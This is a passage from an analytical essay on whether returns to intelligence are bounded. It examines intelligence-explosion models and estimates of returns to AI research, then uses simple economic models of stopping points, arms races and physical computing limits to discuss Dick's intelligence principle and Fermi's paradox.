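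Returns can diminish far more sharply than this without creating a ceiling. In one of Ord's cases, the rate of progress is e^(−*I*), so each extra unit of intelligence cuts the rate by 63 per cent. Intelligence then grows with the logarithm of time, which has no upper limit. Intelligence has a ceiling only if the rate falls to zero at some finite level or shrinks fast enough over time. Suppose that the first machine improves on its designers by 10 per cent and the second improves on the first by 5 per cent. Those two gains are consistent with a ceiling or with none. If the gains keep halving, the total improvement can never exceed about 21 per cent. If each gain is instead 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), there is no ceiling, though intelligence takes about 620 generations to double.

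A real ceiling would have to come from something outside the equation. Ord's candidates include a lack of training data, the limits of silicon chips and neural networks, and the energy available from a single star. Some of these could stop progress well below the greatest physically possible intelligence.

Something must also stop intelligence from becoming infinite. Ord's main candidate is the generation time, the time one AI system takes to produce a better one. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computing speed doubles after two years, and the faster machines then double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, reaching infinity after four years. Reaching infinity this way requires generation times to shrink towards zero. If each generation takes at least a day, intelligence stays finite, because only finitely many generations can occur by any date and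 each adds a finite amount.

Growth can still be very fast. If each generation adds the square of the current level, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Ord thinks a slower path is plausible, in which each generation adds a fixed percentage. Growth would then speed up while generation times fell, become a fast exponential once they could fall no further, and level off near some limit.

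### The argument from chess

Edward Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, in 2018, used computer chess to challenge Good. For more than 30 years the ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line, although computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's skill as a designer might rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence:

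d*I*/d*t* = *k* ln *I*

Intelligence then grows roughly as *t* ln *t*, barely faster than a straight line. A machine with an intelligence of a million would gain intelligence only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand. Felten finds this kind of diminishing return very plausible for machine design but writes that "we can't know for sure". He concludes only that an explosion is not "unquestionably" going to happen, and the chess record is enough to support that.

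The Elo record is not enough to support the logarithmic equation. The line is straight because performance is measured on the Elo scale, while the odds of winning rose exponentially. We cannot tell from the record whether skill at designing machines would behave like an Elo rating or like those odds.

The exponent *a* has the same weakness, because it depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If *I* grows exponentially, ln *I* grows linearly, so one machine's progress can have an *a* of 1 on one scale and 0 on another. Ord shows that growth to infinity in finite time depends less on the scale, because if *I* becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm. But if *I* measures something like the average time between failures, even infinite growth could mean only that a system had stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

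### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they predict. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, because fast growth often ends. A 1960 model fitted the past growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but the population is now only a little over 8 billion.

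Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example is Alan Turing, who was only slightly better at design than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, before the easy ideas had been used up, cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. Both objections are strong, and they leave the thesis a conjecture.

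Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, and that chips are running into limits of energy, money and physics. The argument about ideas applies to machines as well as people, because the problems themselves get harder. But it does not rule out an intelligence explosion, since the number of AIs doing research might grow faster than the difficulty.

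Finally, Thorstad argues that ability rises much more slowly than computing power. In a 2022 survey, Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, which Thorstad finds hard to believe.

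The survey's evidence depends heavily on its units, as Felten's does. Thorstad invites believers to suggest a measure of ability that has grown exponentially, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, now has a good candidate. It measures how long a skilled person needs for the software and research tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this task length doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023. But Ord warns that the measure resembles an average time between failures. It could rise without limit while AI systems still lacked important abilities, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

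In *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to critics such as Thorstad, Tom Davidson and a co-author distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. Ord makes the related point that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year.

Readers of *Rebooting the singularity* disputed whether a copy of an AI system counts as another researcher. One objected that AI systems need exponentially more computing for linear gains in accuracy, and that five copies of ChatGPT do not produce ideas five times as good. A co-author replied that copies can work on different problems at once. If a laboratory could clone Ava, a brilliant engineer, each clone would be better than the next person it could hire, because the best people are scarce. The objector accepted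 this for a few clones but thought that a company staffed only by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots. That seems right, so the value of a large AI workforce depends on how much its members duplicate one another's work.

### Estimates of the return to AI research

Economists' models allow for both duplication and increasing difficulty. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the equation

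d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. As in the formula for research productivity in other fields, a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. A lower λ means that extra researchers add less, for instance because they duplicate one another's work.

Suppose AI does all the research and the computing hardware stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this gives the earlier growth equation with *a* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means *r* = λ/β is above 1. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

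Researchers usually estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the computing needed to run a model at a given level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors, 0.92/0.86, gives an *r* of 1.07.

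Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
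|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several kinds | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. On this evidence, an intelligence explosion is about as likely as not once AI does all the research, if nothing else limits progress.

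It would take a while to tell the two outcomes apart, and diminishing returns strong enough to prevent an explosion would still allow an enormous improvement. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings (a 512-fold improvement) take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. With *r* at 1, nine doublings take 3.4 years. With *r* at 0.83, the estimate for chess, and the same β, progress keeps slowing, but nine doublings still take less than six years.

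Estimates of *r* could be too high because, as Chan and colleagues point out, computing grew rapidly over the periods studied, so some of the progress that researchers credit to software may have come from hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort crudely, by the number of people who publish in a field. Whatever its value now, *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware.

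Treating research as a single quantity may also be a mistake. Tadepalli notes that the usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, much as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing has to be spread over more and more tasks.

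For progress to keep accelerating, the returns on capability and efficiency must both exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely constraint. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the uncertain numbers, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

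### Computing for experiments

These estimates mostly assume that more researchers are enough, but AI researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra thinking can replace experiments. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily substitute computing for researchers, it should respond by using much more computing per employee.

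The companies did, and the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, high enough for extra thinking to keep raising research output even if computing stayed fixed. But AI models also grew enormously over the period, so an experiment close to the size of the latest model needed far more computing. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured computing by how many experiments of that size it could run, the elasticity was about zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an intelligence explosion would be very unlikely.

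Neither result is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. That assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful.

How much computing limits AI progress depends largely on whether researchers need full-size experiments. Forethought argues that experiments and training runs could keep getting faster because better algorithms make them more efficient. Whitfill and Wu reply that if the same algorithms also lead to bigger models, a company can still run only the same number of full-size experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If AI systems get better at making these predictions, computing will limit progress less.

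Even a firm bottleneck could allow a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so that a year's progress would take 12 days. But this limit is extremely sensitive to the elasticity, as it is when economists apply the same formula to a whole economy.

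A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* doubts that the formula works over such a range. The commenter imagines a world with the same amount of computing but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary employee. Applied to that world, the formula could imply that even billions of superintelligences would work only about 30 times as fast as Bob. A real company with thousands of researchers would probably beat that easily. The limit therefore depends on how much thinking already goes into AI research, which is taken as given in the formula.

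### How close AI research is to sustaining itself

AI systems now do a substantial share of AI research. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

Even so, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating without more people and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates that it would do so only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, raised research effort by about 15 per cent. A rough calculation from the previous two years suggests that the actual figure is lower. According to the paper, there is almost no direct evidence of this figure, because studies of how much AI helps researchers do not report improvements in a form that fits the calculation.

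If AI did pass that threshold, training time could still slow its improvement. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so if every improvement needed a new model, a company could complete at most about four rounds a year, however many AI researchers it had. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody yet knows how far a model can be improved this way before they have to train a new one.

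## Whether bounded returns would stop a civilization from seeking more intelligence

A civilization that can make its minds more intelligent does best to stop when a further increase would take more resources than it is worth. Where that point lies depends on how the benefits change as intelligence rises and on how few resources each increase comes to require. Competition with rivals can lead the civilization to seek much more intelligence than it otherwise would.

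### Three stopping points

Let *I* be intelligence in some absolute unit and *c* the cost of one unit. If the benefit is *b* ln *I*, the marginal benefit is *b*/*I*, which equals *c* at

*I* = *b*/*c*

Halving the cost therefore doubles the best level of intelligence.

Suppose instead that the benefit is *M*(1 − e^(−*kI*)), where *M* is the most that intelligence could ever bring and *k* is how quickly the benefit approaches it. The marginal benefit is *kM*e^(−*kI*), which equals *c* at

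*I* = (1/*k*) ln(*kM*/*c*)

Each halving of the cost now adds the same fixed step, (ln 2)/*k*, however often the cost has halved before.

Or the benefit could rise in a straight line to a hard maximum and then stay flat. As long as each unit below the maximum is worth its cost, the civilization buys enough to reach the maximum and never buys more. Here are the best levels if *b* = 1, *M* = 10, *k* = 0.1 and the hard maximum comes at 20 units:

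| Cost per unit | Logarithmic benefit | Saturating benefit | Hard maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 23 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 46 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 69 | 20 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 138 | 20 |

Returns are bounded in the last two columns, but the civilization permanently stops seeking more intelligence only when there is a hard maximum. On the saturating curve, it buys more whenever the cost falls, although it gains very little. It already has 90 per cent of the possible benefit when a unit costs 0.1, and 99.9 per cent when a unit costs 0.001.

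Rising costs can have the same effect as a saturating benefit. If the benefit grows linearly with intelligence but each unit of intelligence takes twice as much computing as the last, halving the price of computing raises the optimal level of intelligence by exactly one unit.

An old civilization also has more reason to make small improvements than a young one. Much of the work of increasing intelligence is research, which a civilization has to do only once. If a better design lasts *T* years, its total benefit is *T* times the yearly benefit, and the best level on the saturating curve becomes (1/*k*) ln(*kMT*/*c*). With *k* = 0.1, planning for a billion years instead of a thousand raises that level by 138 units. This calculation leaves out the resources needed to run the design each year and any preference for earlier benefits.

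### How rivals change the stopping point

Suppose that two civilizations compete for a prize worth *V*, and that each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined intelligence. A civilization with intelligence *x* and a rival at *y* can expect to gain

*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*

One more unit is worth buying as long as *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² is greater than *c*. Both civilizations are in the same position, so they stop at the same level. Setting *y* = *x* gives *V*/(4*x*) = *c*, so each buys

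*x* = *V*/(4*c*)

With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit, each civilization buys 25 units of intelligence, which gives it an even chance of winning and an expected net gain of 25. If both had bought one unit, their chances would have been the same and each would have had an expected net gain of 49. In this model, intelligence only improves a civilization's chance of beating the other, yet both still buy a lot of it. If the cost halves, both buy 50 units, spend as much as before and are no better off.

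With *n* rivals, each buys *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*). Ten rivals would buy only 9 units each, but together they would spend 90 per cent of the prize's value.

The model assumes that doubling one's intelligence always helps as much as it did at lower levels, which is false for some contests. The best chess programs mostly draw with each other, however much more computing one of them has. Suppose that the chance of winning depends on performance, and that performance levels off as 1 − e^(−*kI*). Each side then buys

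*I* = (1/*k*) ln(1 + *kV*/(4*c*))

With *k* = 0.1, a prize of 100 and a cost of 0.01, that is 55 units instead of 2,500. Bounded returns therefore weaken an arms race, but only if they apply to the contest itself. A civilization that had learned all it could use about medicine might still gain much from outwitting an enemy.

### Agreements and the absence of rivals

If the two civilizations agreed to stop at 10 units, each would gain 40 instead of 25. But if one kept to the agreement, the other could buy 21.6 units, win 68 per cent of the time and gain 46.8.

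If the contest repeats and cheating ends the agreement for good, then with these numbers both sides have reason to keep the agreement when the chance of another round is at least 31 per cent. An agreement is therefore plausible between rivals who repeatedly compete over trade or territory, but much less plausible if the winner can destroy the loser, because then there is no next round.

Each side also has to be able to detect cheating. New data centres are hard to hide, but better software may not be visible from outside. And if two civilizations are 1,000 light years apart, neither can learn that the other has broken an agreement until 1,000 years later.

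Even a civilization alone in the galaxy might face pressure to seek more intelligence, because states, companies and artificial minds within it could still compete. This pressure would disappear only if one government or a reliable agreement covered all of them. Dick makes the related point that a culture that fails to improve its intelligence could lose out to AI. A civilization might also be unsure whether it is alone. In the simple contest, if each side thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other exists, each invests 1 per cent as much in intelligence as it would against a known rival. That could still be a lot if survival is at stake.

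### The lowest possible cost of thinking

The cost of intelligence cannot keep halving for ever, at least for minds that erase information as they think. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit takes at least

*E* = *k*ᴮ*T* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. As *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) puts it, each erased bit produces one unit of entropy. Getting rid of that entropy takes less energy in a colder place. At 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the minimum is about 110 times lower.

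Today's computers use far more energy than this limit requires. A 700-watt chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, over 200 million times the minimum for one bit. An operation erases many bits, so the possible improvement is smaller. Suppose it is 100,000-fold and the cost of intelligence falls in proportion. The best level of intelligence would then rise 100,000-fold on the logarithmic curve. On the saturating curve with *k* = 0.1, it would rise by 115 units and then stop.

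Landauer's limit applies only to steps that erase information. Reversible computers, which can run their steps backwards instead of erasing intermediate results, could use less energy, but they would have to run slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* estimates that running at 3 per cent of full speed would reduce the heat to about a thousandth.

A civilization could also use more energy, for example by building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of structures around a star to capture its light. According to *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), a sphere that used 90 per cent of the Sun's output at about 290 kelvins could erase at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

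A larger Dyson sphere would be colder and so need less energy for each bit. But the heat a surface gives off is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the temperature takes 16 times the area and only about doubles the computing. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) concludes that larger, colder spheres may suit computing but bring "strongly diminishing returns".

Another proposal is a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds little or no advantage in nesting, and concludes that the best use of a limited mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. So even a civilization that controls a star would gain less computing power from each additional ton of computer.

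### Minds too large to keep in step

Signals take longer to cross a larger mind, and nothing travels faster than light. If a signal has to cross the whole mind within one processing step, the mind's radius can be at most half the distance light travels in that time. For a computer that takes a billion steps a second, the maximum radius is 15 centimetres. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a mind with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, about the size of the Earth, could take 25 steps a second, while neurons can fire up to about 100 times a second. A mind spread around the Earth's orbit could take only one step every 17 minutes.

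Larger minds are still possible if they consist of small, fast parts that exchange results more slowly, as computers do on the internet. The speed of light limits how closely connected a mind can be more than it limits how much thinking a civilization can do in total. But past a certain size, adding computers is more like hiring more researchers than making one researcher cleverer, and some of the computers' work will overlap.

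Heat also limits a computer's size. A solid computer that produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain, and cooled only through its surface, could have a radius of at most 2 kilometres. That assumes it could run at 3,600 kelvins, about the temperature at which any molecular material melts. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly the heat density of a modern processor, the maximum radius is 29 centimetres. Pumped coolant would allow larger machines, but the pipes take up space and move parts farther apart.

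These limits mean that very large minds need more resources for each further gain in intelligence, which gives a civilization a reason to stop even if greater intelligence would still be useful. But the limits are far above the human level, so they are no reason to stop near it.

### What Dick's reasons support

Dick writes that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, so he bases the intelligence principle on an extrapolation from current trends and some general ideas about evolution. His main reason for the principle is that knowledge and intelligence have survival value.

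Survival is a reason to seek more intelligence only while more of it improves survival by enough to justify the resources it takes. Up to the stopping point, a society following either the principle or the stopping rule would keep improving its intelligence. Past that point, further improvement leaves fewer resources for everything else, including defence. The warning that a society would refuse such improvements "at its own peril" is convincing if the society has rivals and greater intelligence still helps it compete with them. The warning is much weaker for a secure society with no rivals.

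Dick's example of *Homo sapiens* outcompeting the other hominids has a similar problem because, as he notes, the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years. Human groups kept competing during that time, so competition does not always keep raising intelligence. The burden of growing and feeding a large brain could explain why its capacity stopped increasing. Dick could fairly reply that the principle is about culture, which people can direct towards a goal and which changes much faster than biological evolution. But then the success of *Homo sapiens* is only an analogy.

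Whether bounded benefits could contradict the principle also depends on what "to the extent intelligence can be improved" means. If it means "as far as physics allows", the principle is a bold prediction, and bounded benefits could make it false. If it means "as far as is worthwhile", the principle is probably true but predicts little, because a civilization that stopped at 20 units would fit it as well as one that reached a billion. A ceiling on intelligence itself would not contradict the principle on either reading, because a civilization at that ceiling would have improved its intelligence as far as it could.

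Dick's larger conclusion, that most old civilizations are artificial, requires a much weaker assumption than the principle. A civilization that wanted minds no more intelligent than people might still prefer artificial ones, because they are easy to copy and could live in places that would kill a human. Bounded returns could therefore stop the growth of intelligence without stopping the move from biology to machines. Moral objections, which are separate from bounded returns, might still prevent that move.

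Webb (2023), in *Exploring an extention of Dick's "intelligence principle"*, revisits the principle in light of recent technology and argues for extending it slightly. An extension that keeps Dick's central claim would still need the missing assumption about what further intelligence is worth.

### Knowledge for its own sake

Dick expects artificial minds to be driven to improve knowledge and intelligence, and to keep studying younger cultures whether or not the minds want to talk to them. A civilization that values intelligence in itself may have a reason to keep seeking more of it after the practical benefits have run out.

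Suppose that it values each unit of intelligence at *v*, in addition to a saturating practical benefit. If *v* is less than *c*, the stopping point becomes

*I* = (1/*k*) ln(*kM*/(*c* − *v*))

With *M* = 10, *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.1, the best level of intelligence is 23 when *v* is 0, 30 when *v* is 0.05 and 46 when *v* is 0.09. When *v* reaches 0.1, there is no stopping point, and only a shortage of resources can end the growth. Bounded returns therefore would not stop a civilization that values intelligence for its own sake, provided it values it enough.

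A civilization that values knowledge, rather than intelligence for its own sake, still treats intelligence as a means to an end. If each further unit of intelligence adds less knowledge than the last, the civilization will eventually do better to spend its resources on telescopes or experiments. Survival pressure is also no reason to expect this taste for knowledge to become common, since a society gains no advantage by spending resources on knowledge it can never use.

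A civilization might even run out of things to learn. *Permanence*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković's essay on Karl Schroeder's 2002 novel of the same name, describes an argument that Vladimir Khlumov put in a short story and the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov later developed. They suggest that intelligence can show itself only by working on facts about the world. If a finite amount of information describes the whole world, a civilization could eventually process all of it, and there would be nothing left for intelligence to work on.

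Knowing all the facts does not solve every problem. A chess player knows the rules and can see the whole board, yet nobody can play perfectly. Similarly, a civilization that knew every law of physics could still look for better proofs, designs and strategies. It would be more likely to run out of questions worth the effort of answering than to run out of questions altogether.

### Intelligence as a temporary adaptation

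Schroeder's novel is more pessimistic, since its civilizations lose the intelligence they have gained. Its characters find that earlier species travelled between the stars, some for millions of years, but none stayed conscious for its whole history. Ćirković connects this to adaptationism, the view that natural selection explains most traits of living things. On this view, intelligence lasts only as long as it helps organisms survive and reproduce.

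One character compares people with crocodiles. People could live in a swamp with the help of machines, but only while their society kept the machines working. After any serious upheaval the crocodiles would take over again, because they only have to swim and eat. The character also argues that mastering a skill means no longer having to think about it. People once had to think hard about how to throw a spear, but no longer do. A species that mastered physics as thoroughly could keep its technology running by instinct, and would eventually have no use for thought.

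The stopping rule can represent this. Suppose that instinct does the work of *S* units of intelligence at no cost, and that the benefit is *b* ln(*I* + *S*). The best level is then

*I* = *b*/*c* − *S*

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, a species with no useful instincts needs 10 units of intelligence, one whose instincts replace 4 units needs 6, and one whose instincts replace all 10 needs none. According to Ćirković, the adaptationist argument also implies a hard maximum, because a species cannot be better than perfectly adapted to its environment.

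Replacing intelligence with instinct works only if the environment stays much the same. Instinct takes few resources to solve familiar problems but may be useless for new ones. Suppose that a change in climate cuts the value of a species' instincts from 10 units to 2. The species then needs 8 units of intelligence to make up the loss, and rebuilding that much could take far too long. A species that kept some intelligence in reserve would be more likely to survive. Natural selection doesn't plan ahead, so it might still remove the reserve if such changes were rare, whereas a civilization can plan for them.

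Ćirković objects that a civilization could protect itself with "concentric rings" of safeguards, each taking over when the one before it fails. Suppose it has ten independent safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in any thousand years, and repairs them every thousand years. The chance that all ten fail in the same period is one in 10 billion, and the chance that this happens at some point in a billion years is about one in 10,000. Real safeguards would be less reliable, because a war or a change in values could disable several at once. But the example shows that decline is not inevitable just because each safeguard eventually fails.

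He also points out that adaptationism is poor at explaining mass extinctions, in which luck can matter more than how well adapted a species is. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) adds that complex living systems need not all evolve by natural selection. Some could, for example, inherit traits their parents had acquired. An artificial civilization would come close to this, since it could copy its knowledge and aims into each new generation. The decline Schroeder describes is possible, but seems least likely for the kind of civilization Dick expects.

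### Harms that grow with intelligence

In *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021), the biologist Stefan Arold asks why only one lineage on Earth developed the kind of intelligence that produces advanced technology. Flight evolved several times, and many animals use tools, learn from one another or have complex societies. Arold argues that other species could have overcome the physical obstacles, including a large brain's energy needs. He suggests that human-like intelligence is usually a disadvantage overall, because some of its harms grow as intelligence increases.

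Capuchin monkeys, for example, are clever and have complicated social lives. They find food that most other animals can't reach, but they also spend a lot of time on harassment and dangerous games, and their main cause of death is fighting with other capuchins. Arold also thinks that complex brains are more prone to mental illness. Finally, intelligence can help a species exploit a resource until it runs out. On some islands in Thailand, macaques use stone tools to open shellfish so efficiently that they have severely reduced the supply. If the shellfish become too few or too small, the tools will no longer be worth using.

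Arold speculates that human ancestors escaped these harms because their brains grew quickly while they lived at very low densities, typically about 10 people per 100 square kilometres. With so few neighbours, conflict within the species mattered less.

The fact that this happened only once is weak evidence for Arold's theory. The first species to develop advanced technology on any planet will find that no other species there has done so, whether or not intelligence is usually harmful. It may also take over other species' habitats and prevent them from developing such technology later. Arold's examples show that intelligence can cause harm, but not that the harm usually outweighs the benefits.

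The theory is also about biological evolution, and only some of these harms would carry over to artificial minds. Designers might be able to leave out whatever makes capuchins fight or people ill. Exhausting resources is harder to avoid. Suppose that a fishery's lasting catch is proportional to *e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of its full capacity that fishers exploit. The catch peaks at *e* = 0.5 and is 36 per cent lower at *e* = 0.8. Better fishing methods do harm if rivals who fail to cooperate use them to reach 0.8, but a single owner could use the same methods to take the maximum lasting catch with less work.

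### What to expect of old civilizations

Earth-like planets in our galaxy are on average about 6.4 billion years old, according to estimates that Ćirković cites, while the Earth is about 4.6 billion. If there are other civilizations, many could therefore be more than a billion years older than ours. We see no sign of them, which is known as Fermi's paradox.

If Dick is right, old civilizations consist of artificial minds that can repair themselves and don't need to live on planets. They would be more interested in listening to young civilizations than in talking to them, so at best we might overhear the signals they send one another.

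A civilization that wanted as much computing as possible should be easier to notice. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* argues that it would tend to turn its whole galaxy into a "blackbox", hiding the light of the stars, and that no societies on that scale seem to exist. Their apparent absence is some evidence against a universe full of old civilizations that all improve intelligence to the physical limit, but civilizations may instead be rare, young or unable to spread so far.

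A civilization that stopped seeking more intelligence because returns were bounded could be almost invisible from another star. Ten billion minds that each used 20 watts, about as much as an adult's brain, would need 200 gigawatts, or about one part in 2,000 trillion of the Sun's output. Even if each mind used a million times more power, together they would need only about one part in 2 billion.

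Stopping at a modest level of intelligence would not prevent a civilization from spreading. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 258*, Webb describes a calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who found that six hours of a star's energy output would be enough to start colonizing its galaxy and others nearby with self-copying probes. Filling our galaxy would take only a few million years, and only one civilization would have to choose to do it. Bounded returns to intelligence therefore can't explain by themselves why we see no other civilizations, since a civilization could want more territory without wanting more intelligence.

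If Schroeder's idea is right, we should expect to find ruins and descendants that live without tools. The palaeontologist David Raup suggested in 1987 that animals on other planets might evolve the ability to communicate by radio. Ćirković explains that their signals could last much longer than a civilization's, so the first radio signal we find from another planet might come from a species that has never built anything.

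According to Arold's theory, few planets would produce a technological species, and most of those species would soon damage the resources they depend on. The few that lasted a long time would have learned to limit what they took, so they too might be hard to see from far away.
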